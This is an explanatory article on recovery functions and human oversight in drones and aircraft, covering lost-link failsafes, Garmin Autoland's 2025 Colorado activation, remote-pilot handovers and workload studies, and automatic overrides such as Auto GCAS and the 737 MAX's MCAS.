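Waiting before responding to a lost signal filters out brief radio dropouts. Suppose an autopilot treats the link as lost after 10 s and then holds for 5 s before returning. A drone on an automatic mission at 15 m/s will fly another 150 m along its route before it stops, and the remote pilot has 15 s to reconnect before it turns back. Under manual control the timeout must be short, because PX4 keeps applying the last stick position it received until the timeout ends. If the pilot was holding the stick forward when the signal failed, the drone keeps flying forward.

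ArduPilot's fixed-wing software can continue its lost-link response after the radio signal comes back, until the pilot selects another mode. This keeps a weak signal from repeatedly interrupting the aircraft's return flight. But if the pilot moved the mode switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode as soon as the signal comes back, which could surprise a pilot who had tried several switch positions.

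Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to turn, climb or wait. Nobody can follow these instructions for an uncrewed aircraft with a lost link, so controllers have to move the other traffic. To do that, they need to know where the uncrewed aircraft will turn, how high it will fly and when it will arrive. They can work around a drone that will circle for two minutes and then fly home at 90 m. If it might go home, divert or land on the spot, depending on its battery, they have to keep a much larger area clear. A useful lost-link plan therefore covers how a second fault would change what the aircraft does.

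One PX4 setting deliberately omits the failsafe alarm when a drone in manual flight loses contact with its hand controller. The drone hovers as if the pilot had commanded it. The setting is meant for operations where a hover is expected, such as several drones sharing one ground station. It avoids an unnecessary alarm for the remote pilot, but it also makes a lost connection look like a human decision.

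### Deciding when to give up the flight

The drone cannot resume its mission once the parachute is open, so a false trigger from the monitor ends a flight that would have been fine. The monitor can also fail to trigger the parachute when it is needed, which allows a dangerous flight to continue.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied this trade-off in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated hexarotor, a drone with six rotors. It flew a planned path inside a box-shaped geofence, and its only recovery function was to stop the rotors and open a parachute. The researchers set a penalty of 1 point for leaving the box and an adjustable penalty of α points for opening the parachute. Staying inside without opening the parachute carried no penalty.

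The effect of α is easiest to see when the monitor has only one chance to open the parachute. If the drone has a probability p of leaving the box, the average penalty for flying on is p points. The penalty for opening the parachute is α, assuming that it keeps the drone inside, so the monitor should open it when p is greater than α. This threshold is a 10% risk when α = 0.1 and a 50% risk when α = 0.5. In a continuing flight, the monitor can also wait for better information, as long as the drone stays within the recoverable set.

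The researchers compared two rules for opening the parachute:

- The fixed-distance rule opened it whenever the drone came within a set distance of the geofence, whatever its speed or direction.
- The learned rule combined the drone's distance from the boundary with its velocity and the wind. It could therefore treat a drone flying along the boundary differently from one heading across it.

Lazarus and colleagues used a weighted sum of a few measurements instead of a neural network so that the learned rule would be easy to check. Training was difficult because a learning program has to try random actions, and opening the parachute even once ends the flight. In early attempts, the drone opened its parachute on every flight. The researchers solved this by first training the program on flights that used the fixed-distance rule.

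They then tested both rules in random winds strong enough to push an unprotected drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The learned rule consistently gave a better balance between keeping the drone inside and avoiding unnecessary parachute deployments. This is good evidence that a monitor should use speed and wind as well as distance. But the test used one short route, and the simulated parachute slowed only the drone's descent. A real parachute drifts with the wind and could carry the drone across the boundary.

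Dangerous flights were also much more common in the simulation than they should be in commercial service. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous flight and wrongly opens the parachute on 1% of the others. If 250 of 1,000 flights are dangerous, the monitor makes 250 necessary interventions and 7 or 8 unnecessary ones. If only one flight in 1,000 is dangerous, it makes one necessary intervention and about 10 unnecessary ones. A monitor that does very well in a stress test may therefore make mostly unnecessary interventions in daily use.

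PX4 handles the same trade-off with thresholds and timers. It can terminate a flight if the drone tilts too far from the commanded angle, but by default only if the tilt lasts for one second. With a longer timer, fewer gusts would trigger termination, but a failing drone would lose more height that the parachute may need.

### How Garmin Autoland works

The most elaborate safe mode in regular service is probably Emergency Autoland, which the cockpit electronics maker Garmin developed for small crewed aeroplanes. If the pilot can no longer fly, the system diverts to an airport and lands without human help. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

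Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also activate by itself after a long period without pilot input, after unstable flight, or after a loss of cabin pressure. According to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, a loss of cabin pressure first triggers a separate emergency descent mode. This mode turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and takes it down to 15,000 feet, unless the manufacturer has chosen other values. If nobody has switched it off by then, Autoland activates.

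According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system checks for a response from the pilot after the descent and activates if there is none. A delay of two minutes before an automatic takeover leaves time to cancel. After that, a pilot can still cancel at any moment with the autopilot disconnect button. Otherwise, the flight proceeds as follows:

1. Autoland sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency.
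2. It flies straight and level for 25 s, unless terrain is too close, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft.
3. It ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining endurance if that is less. The ranking considers weather, wind and runway length. Autoland is unlikely to choose an airport with more than 15 million passengers a year or one without a published satellite approach.
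4. It flies to the runway using satellite navigation, with a radio altimeter to measure height for the landing. It then brakes to a stop and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.
5. It keeps broadcasting to warn other pilots that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

Autoland cannot detect other traffic or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. Older software may select a closed runway. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. Controllers can plan around most of these limits because the aircraft broadcasts its destination, runway and time until landing, much as a lost-link plan would provide this information for a drone.

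Automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three sets of key equipment. Garmin considered this too expensive for small aircraft and argued that a system used only in emergencies could be less reliable. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that the chance of a good outcome is "really quite low" once the pilot is lost. The FAA and EASA generally accepted the argument.

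Whether an automatic landing system makes a flight safer depends heavily on the pilots' condition. Suppose the system would fail once in 1,000 landings. If passengers with no pilot would crash nine times out of ten, it would save almost everyone. But it would make the flight more dangerous if it took over from two healthy pilots who would fail only once in 100,000 landings.

### The Colorado landing

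On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. This account comes from a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*.

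Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled Autoland, but they decided to leave it on and monitor it. The company cited cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained pressure loss and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design as its reasons. To regain full use of the radio, the pilots would have had to cancel the automatic landing too. The Air Current reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded one of them saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency.

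Meanwhile, Autoland's synthetic voice told the airport's tower that the flight had a "pilot incapacitation" and would land in 19 minutes. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. On the emergency frequency, another pilot heard a voice that seemed to come through an oxygen mask, saying that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure. That explanation was correct, but the tower recording contains Autoland's report of pilot incapacitation instead.

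The aircraft landed safely. Before the company explained what had happened, news outlets had already wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* originally made this claim, and the site later added a link to a correction. Local firefighters were reportedly puzzled that neither man needed treatment.

The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that a partly incapacitated pilot may also use it. The company relied instead on a US rule that lets a pilot deviate from any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing, which a pilot supervising it would need to know.

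AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, was still deciding whether the event met its criteria. Neither agency appears to have published findings by early December 2026, so the explanation of the pilots' choice still comes from their employer. One successful landing also gives almost no information about how often the system would fail.

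Garmin has continued to expand the system's use. In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), a spokeswoman said Autoland had performed as expected and the company was learning from the event. In September 2026, Pilatus announced US and European approval of Autoland on its PC-12 PRO turboprop. According to *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026), that version is still primarily for pilot incapacitation.

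### A correct warning with the wrong reason

The false report came from a fixed script of radio messages, which the UK notice lists. Autoland first transmits a mayday stating only that the aircraft has activated an emergency landing system, which was true in Colorado. The next message includes the words "pilot incapacitation", whatever caused the activation.

Autoland could not detect whether the pilots were conscious. It had detected low cabin pressure, and nobody had cancelled the sequence. The system cannot always distinguish pilots who choose to leave it on from pilots who have passed out. Garmin's designers had treated the lack of a response as proof of incapacity because that was the emergency they expected.

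Assuming the worst is sensible both when the system decides whether to land the aircraft and when people on the ground prepare for its arrival. The UK notice tells controllers and airports to expect a medical emergency. But the broadcast presented an assumption as a fact. The message "Cabin pressure lost, no pilot response" would have given controllers the same reason to prepare an ambulance without ruling out that the crew were awake.

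The same mistake could affect a delivery drone. Suppose a damaged sensor reports a low voltage, and the drone lands in a car park with the message "battery empty". The remote pilot gets a prompt alert and knows where the drone is. The company then replaces a healthy battery, leaves the damaged sensor in place and sends the drone out again. A message giving the measured voltage and the threshold would have been more useful, because an engineer could have compared the reading with the charge left in the battery.

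## How an aircraft hands control to a remote pilot

A remote pilot who takes over a drone was not flying it when the trouble began, so the pilot has to learn from the alert and the screen what went wrong, what the drone is doing now and how long it can wait for a command.

### From the alarm to the return of control

The drone near the helipad could hand over control in these steps:

1. The safety monitor has corrected the drone three times at the geofence, so it puts the drone into a hover and requests a pilot. A remote pilot who notices something odd can also start the handover.
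2. The ground station sounds an alarm and highlights that drone among the six on the screen.
3. The screen shows the cause and the current state: three corrections at the helipad geofence, hovering 40 m from it, nine minutes of battery left.
4. The pilot reviews this and accepts the drone with a deliberate action, separate from silencing the alarm.
5. The drone stops following its own software and starts following the pilot's commands.
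6. The drone reports that the pilot has control, and the pilot checks with a small command that it responds.
7. The pilot steers past the helipad, gives the software a corrected route and returns control. The drone confirms this change too.

Similar steps apply when one remote pilot passes an aircraft to another. In May 2022, NASA researchers asked 13 pilots, air traffic controllers and dispatchers how this should work for large uncrewed cargo aircraft. Wolter and Davikoff report in *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* that the group wanted software to fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, height, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The receiving pilot would still verify each item, and could review the flight before accepting it. Some suggested that both pilots watch the flight for a while before and after the transfer, but others objected that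 this would limit how many aircraft each pilot could handle. The group could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass. These are expert opinions about a future system, and the researchers did not test them.

A transfer of control can cause an accident if the new controls are not set to match what the aircraft is doing. On 25 April 2006, the pilot of a Predator B, a large US border-patrol drone, switched control from one ground console to another without first matching their controls. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reports that the pilot was in a hurry and skipped the checklist. On the second console, a lever that normally adjusted the camera was in a position that cut off the fuel once that console took control. The engine stopped, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB included the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor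 in the probable cause, and listed repeated console lockups among the contributing factors. The same hazard exists when software hands control to a person. If the throttle stick on a drone's hand controller is down, the drone may start to descend as soon as the pilot takes control. A ground station can prevent this by blocking the transfer until the controls match what the aircraft is doing.

If no pilot accepts control, the drone keeps hovering for as long as the battery allows. With nine minutes of battery left and a four-minute trip to a landing place, it has to leave within five minutes, preferably sooner. Meanwhile, the ground station can repeat the alarm and call a second pilot.

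If the link fails during the handover, the pilot can be mistaken about whether they have control. For example, if the pilot's acceptance reaches the drone but the drone's confirmation is lost, the drone waits for commands from someone who thinks the software is still flying it. Adding more confirmations does not fully solve the problem, because the last message can always get lost. It is safer for the drone to follow the pilot only while fresh signals keep arriving, and otherwise to return to a safe mode and its lost-link plan. The ground station should show that the pilot has control only after the drone has reported it. The position of a switch is not enough, because the aircraft can stay partly in automatic mode, as the Australian pilot's did.

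### How long a remote pilot takes to respond

Several delays add up before a pilot's command has any effect:

takeover time = link delay + time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the link takes 0.5 s in each direction, and the pilot needs 2 s to notice the alarm, 6 s to understand the problem and 3 s to enter a command. The total delay is 12 s, during which a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 180 m. A link with no delay would save only 1 s, so a clearer screen would probably help more.

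NASA measured most of this delay in a 2019 simulation. For *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots each fly one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute sessions. They carried out surveillance tasks and had to keep clear of other traffic. Each session included six scripted conflicts that would end in a loss of safe separation if the pilot did nothing. The researchers measured the time from each alert until the pilot sent the first avoidance command.

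| Situation | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| One aircraft | 12.14 s |
| Three aircraft | 15.01 s |
| Five aircraft | 15.24 s |
| One alert, for an aircraft the pilot was not viewing | 15.05 s |
| Two alerts at once, for the aircraft the pilot was not viewing | 29.88 s |

Increasing the number of aircraft from three to five made almost no difference, but two alerts at once made a large difference because pilots usually dealt with the aircraft already on their main display before turning to the other. They could hear an alarm for any aircraft, but had to click on that aircraft before they could see the traffic around it or send it a command.

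The two urgent alert levels were yellow, which left time to consult air traffic control before turning, and red, which required immediate action. A red heading on the pilots' displays meant a loss of safe separation within 25 s, so a pilot who took almost 30 s to act would be too late if the conflict was already red when the alarm sounded.

Even so, Monk and colleagues found that the pilots could generally keep a safe distance from other traffic with five aircraft. Their surveillance work became much less efficient, which suggests they protected safety by letting other tasks wait. Pilots in a quiet delivery operation may respond more slowly than these pilots, who were busy and had six conflicts in 40 minutes. A pilot who has not touched the controls for an hour could take longer to notice an alarm.

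Drivers of automated cars respond much faster on average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of many experiments, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 s, with study means ranging from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. These figures are a poor estimate for remote pilots because the tasks differ. A driver can see the road and already has a steering wheel in front of them, whereas NASA's pilots had to find the right aircraft, choose a new heading or height and send it.

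### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Under US rules for small drones, one person may not act as remote pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and flight operations. Companies want many more aircraft per pilot because pilots are expensive. The evidence on whether this is safe is mixed, largely because the pilots studied had different jobs.

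The most favourable results come from a study by Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), pilots supervised simulated delivery drones for an hour at a time, with a target of either 25–30 or 80–100 drones in the air. They dealt with passing crewed aircraft and a change in the weather while sensors recorded their heart rate, eye movements and muscle activity. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and mostly stayed in the normal range. The pilots also kept a good understanding of the situation.

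These results don't debunk the theory that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse, although Adams and colleagues say they do. Only six pilots provided data for the busiest condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and every pilot flew it in the second session, when practice may have offset the extra work. The tasks also suited large fleets. Wing's drones respond to many events on their own, the encounters with crewed aircraft were not meant to require a pause, and the bad weather called for pausing the whole operation with a single command, which takes no longer for 100 drones than for 25. The study therefore supports large fleets when the pilot mainly watches and can stop everything at once, but it provides little evidence about a pilot who has to take over individual drones.

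Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes another simulation, in which pilots had more trouble. They supervised four aircraft successfully even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at once.

Participants in a study by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology said they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would have to leave routine work to automation, Aerospace America reported in January 2026. The researchers thought that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. The concerns about ten aircraft came from people looking at static mock-ups, so the study did not measure a point at which performance collapses, although one consultant took the change from four to ten as the first practical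 limit on aircraft per supervisor. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

### The Wisk and NASA simulation

On 15 July, Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit, announced the results of a simulation with NASA. One supervisor on the ground managed three autonomous aircraft at a time. The simulation linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to NASA's nearby full-scale airport tower simulator. The aircraft flew fixed instrument routes among conventional traffic between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 km apart.

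The supervisors spoke with air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. Over four days, they handled routine flights and emergencies. Brinkmann, who reported on the simulation for Aerospace America, writes that the scenarios included missed approaches, landings at alternative airports and simultaneous emergencies for one supervisor. Wisk would not tell him how many flights the teams simulated.

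The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks took, how well supervisors understood the situation and how heavy they found the workload. Wisk concluded that one person can supervise three aircraft safely and efficiently, but its announcement gives no figures for any of these measures, for the number of supervisors who took part or for how often they made mistakes. The simulation shows that the arrangement can work with real controllers and current procedures. It is weak evidence on safety, because rare failures are unlikely to show up in a few days of testing and the conclusion comes from a company that needs the arrangement to make money.

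*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) lists growing cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots among NASA's reasons for the research. A NASA-sponsored working group is still trying to find how few people can safely oversee a given number of aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

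Testers have been more cautious in real flights with larger aircraft. Near Ottawa in May, one mission commander directed an autonomous Cessna 150 and a helicopter in a simulated rescue, with a safety pilot aboard each (Ryan, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test*). A safety pilot can take over without a radio link and can feel what the aircraft is doing, so such flights cannot show how well a remote handover would work.

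### Waiting for a busy pilot

Even a fast remote pilot can handle only one call for help at a time. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 aircraft, each of which calls once every two hours on average, and each call takes an average of three minutes to handle. The pilot then averages 10 calls an hour and spends 30 minutes on them, so they are busy half the time.

That sounds comfortable, but the calls do not arrive evenly. If they come at random and their handling times also vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual model), the mean wait before the pilot starts on a call is:

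mean wait = mean handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The average wait here is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or three minutes. Half the calls are answered immediately, and the rest wait six minutes on average. About 30% of all calls wait more than three minutes, and one in 20 waits almost 14 minutes or more. In practice, each aircraft therefore needs a safe mode that lasts much longer than the average wait.

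The wait grows quickly as the pilot gets busier:

| Aircraft | Share of time the pilot is busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 minute | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes | 33% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |

The model overestimates the longest waits, because an aircraft that is already waiting will not call again. But it is too optimistic in assuming that aircraft get into trouble independently. A gust front, a network failure or a faulty map can affect many at once, as the wind did to the drones over Melbourne. If all 20 aircraft call together and each call takes three minutes, the last aircraft waits 57 minutes. Few multirotor drones can hover that long, so most would have to land or fly home without help.

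A company can shorten the waits without hiring more pilots. If two pilots share 40 aircraft and either can take any call, each is still busy half the time, but the mean wait falls from three minutes to one. However, the pilot who answers may know less about that aircraft and the area below it. Engineers can also reduce nuisance interventions. If half of the 10 calls an hour are unnecessary, eliminating them also cuts the mean wait from three minutes to one. The ground station should put urgent calls first, since a drone with two minutes of battery left cannot wait behind one that has landed safely in a field.

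### An automated pilot that avoids the danger itself

Another option is to make the aircraft capable enough that it rarely has to call for help. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compared the two approaches in a flight simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each of the 28 participants played an analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft flown by an automated pilot. They had to identify ships along a coast, some of which were armed and would damage the aircraft if it came within range.

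One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and participants had to redirect it around armed ships. The other avoided the ships by itself, using route planning and a control-barrier safety filter. Participants tried each version under both light and heavy workloads.

With few ships, the aircraft took almost no damage in either version. With more and faster ships, damage rose when participants had to intervene but stayed low in most trials when the aircraft avoided ships automatically. Results also varied much less from person to person with automatic avoidance. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined damage and mission time, the middle half of participants spanned 0.163 with the fixed pattern and 0.057 with automatic avoidance. Missions took longer with automatic avoidance because the aircraft flew around the danger.

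Under the heavy workload, the share of participants who correctly answered a question about the situation also fell, from 70.3% with the fixed pattern to 44.4% with automatic avoidance. Part of that drop may come from differences between the questions. In the paper's examples, people who used the fixed pattern had to say how many red targets had appeared, while those with automatic avoidance had to name the emptiest part of the search area. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station equally in both versions, so a pilot's gaze is a poor test of whether they are following the flight.

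The participants' understanding mattered when the filter failed. In a few trials there were so many ships that the filter could not find a command that satisfied all its limits. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into the danger zone unless the participant noticed and redirected it. The remedy is fairly simple, because software can detect when its calculation has found no solution and could then raise an alarm and start a safe mode.

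The participants were mostly young people from the university and the surrounding area who were not working as pilots, and they sat in the simulated aircraft instead of at a remote station. The effects may therefore differ in size for remote pilots. But the study is good evidence that automation can prevent most of the damage and still leave people less ready for the cases it cannot handle.

### Whether a handover makes the flight safer

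One argument for handovers is that pilots often solve problems that designers did not foresee. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. A recovery function can respond only to situations that its designers had in mind, so removing the pilot would also remove this ability to improvise. However, the figures leave out incidents in which pilots failed or made matters worse.

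The argument against handing control to a remote pilot is that software handles the easy parts of the flight and leaves the person only the hardest moments. That person may have been watching other aircraft and may not have flown by hand for months. Neogi and colleagues also accept this problem, warning that a safety analysis may not be able to count on a pilot who lacks the time, awareness or practised skill to respond. NASA's measured response times suggest, as a rough limit, that a designer should not rely on a remote pilot for anything that must happen within 15 s, or within 30 s if two aircraft may need help at the same time. These times are averages, so many responses will be slower.

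Earlier alerts help with problems that develop slowly, such as a weakening battery, but a more sensitive threshold also produces more calls. Suppose alerts reach the pilot of the 20 aircraft five minutes sooner, but calls rise from 10 to 15 an hour. The mean wait then rises from three minutes to nine, so on average the pilot reaches each problem a minute later than before.

Removing the handover works best for fast, well-understood dangers such as a geofence or an approaching aircraft. *GURU* recommends roughly this division, in which the aircraft handle time-critical movement and the person sets goals, authorises actions and deals with exceptions. The person need not steer. The pilot of the hovering drone could choose whether to reroute, return home or land in a nearby field, and leave the flying to the autopilot. This takes less skill than manual control, and a delay of a few seconds in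 the link hardly matters.

The experts in NASA's handoff study generally preferred that an overloaded pilot keep the faulty aircraft and pass the healthy ones to a colleague. That way, the pilot who has followed the problem from the start continues to deal with it, and the colleague receives flights that are quick to understand. But if a healthy aircraft is approaching a crowded airport and the faulty one is cruising far from other traffic, the experts thought it might be safer to pass on the faulty one.

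## When the aircraft overrides a human pilot

The remote pilot who takes over the drone near the helipad may push the stick the wrong way and send the drone back towards the geofence. The safety monitor can detect this as easily as it detected the navigation software's mistake, but correcting it would mean overruling the person responsible for the flight. Designers have to decide in advance whether the pilot or the monitor has final authority. Makers of crewed aircraft have disagreed about this since the 1980s, and most of the evidence comes from their aircraft.

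### Hard limits, soft limits and off switches

On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it flies safely. This is called envelope protection, and how much authority it leaves the pilot can vary.

| Design | What the pilot can do | Airliner example |
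|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Nothing beyond the limit while the protection works | The Airbus A320 stops rolling at 67° of bank, however far the pilot moves the stick |
| Soft limit | Exceed the limit by pushing harder | The Boeing 777's control wheel pushes back beyond 35° of bank, but a pilot can overpower it |
| Off switch | Remove the protection | A switch in the 777 cockpit disconnects the main flight computers |

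A hard limit helps most when the pilot has no time to fly precisely. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too large. An A320 pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers keep the angle just below the point of stall. Without this limit, the pilot would have to find that angle by feel.

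Supporters of soft limits reply that a pilot may have to break a limit to survive. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power and the crew lost control. The crew pulled out at about 5g, twice the load airliners are normally designed for. They damaged the tail but landed safely. With a hard limit of 2.5g, the aircraft would have needed much more height to pull out. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

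Hard limits become dangerous when the sensors are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same value as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed. According to Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, the stall protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off by holding the stick back. They later switched off one of the air-data units, which put the controls into a simpler mode without that protection. EASA then ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for doing this, which in effect let them turn off the protection with a switch that was not labelled for that purpose.

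### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a fighter pilot who is about to fly into the ground. US F-16s have carried it since 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into terrain. Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tests aircraft, names the leading causes as disorientation, fixation on a target and loss of consciousness under high g, which leaves a pilot unable to respond to a warning.

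The system is a form of run-time assurance with a human as the complex function. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, outline its sequence:

1. It measures the aircraft's position and motion and looks up the terrain ahead in a stored digital map.
2. It projects the path that an escape manoeuvre would follow from that moment, allowing for errors in the map and the measurements.
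3. It compares the path with a simplified profile of the terrain and works out how much time remains.
4. When the time runs out, it checks its own data and commands the escape.
5. It alerts the pilot and records the event.

The F-16's escape manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the system first prompts the pilot to act and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

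The height lost in a pull-up sets the timing. A rough estimate is:

height lost = speed² × (1 − cosine of dive angle) ÷ ((n − 1) × g)

Here n is the load in multiples of gravity and g is the acceleration due to gravity. EurAsian Times reports that on 2 March 2021 an F-22 pilot lost sight of another aircraft in a practice dogfight and dived towards the Pacific. The system took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42° down and a speed of 800 mph. At 5g, the formula gives a height loss of about 2,750 feet. The jet lost 2,790 feet and came within 1,730 feet of the water. The match is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the time needed to roll and any change in speed, and the F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5g. The jet was descending at almost 800 feet per second, so if the system had waited two more seconds, the jet would have come within about 160 feet of the water.

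*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists the system's requirements in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the jet or disrupt a deliberate low pass. Because preventing a crash ranks below not interfering, the system waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up.

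This order makes sense, though it seems backwards for a safety system, because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and it saves nobody when it is off. In one study of pilots' trust that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off. That would remove the protection that matters most when a pilot cannot act. According to Defence Blog, the system takes a lack of pilot input into account. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, points to a cockpit video of a recovery that the pilot was unable to fly.

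Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the latest count, saying the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figure on 2 December, along with Israel's plan to install the system on its own F-16s. Hobbs and Li gave the same numbers in 2023. Either the system has saved no F-16s since then, or Lockheed, which helped develop it, is repeating an old total.

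The count also depends on what qualifies as a save. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saving three F-22s between 2016 and 2021, while Lockheed considers only one of those a definite save. Someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without help, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but hard if the pilot was already pulling up.

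There is less evidence about how often the system intervenes unnecessarily. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, reported that by autumn 2010 tests had covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of service, the true failure rate is probably below one in 560. But a pull-up can work and still be unnecessary, and the totals of lives saved leave out unnecessary pull-ups in service. Continued adoption is an indirect sign that pilots tolerate the system. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

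### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise more readily at a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the control forces acceptable. When the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

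One activation of MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5° in just over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the control column, which stops unwanted nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. The system limited how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but not the total movement. If a pilot reversed only 2° of each 2.5° movement, five activations would leave the stabiliser 2.5° further nose-down.

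MCAS used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and did not compare its reading with the other's. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found from the flight data recorder that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

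Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual. An alert should have warned the pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. The pilots could see and hear the trim wheels turning beside them. They knew something was moving the stabiliser, but they did not know what it was or why it kept starting again.

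The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot in the cockpit helped that crew stop MCAS by using two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely, but their maintenance log entry listed instrument warnings and did not mention the switches. The flight data recorder had recorded a full trace of the event, but nobody examined it before the next crew took off.

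MCAS overrode the pilots without telling them, although the flight recorder captured its commands, the faulty sensor reading and the pilots' responses. This record allowed investigators to explain the crash, but it did not help the people on board.

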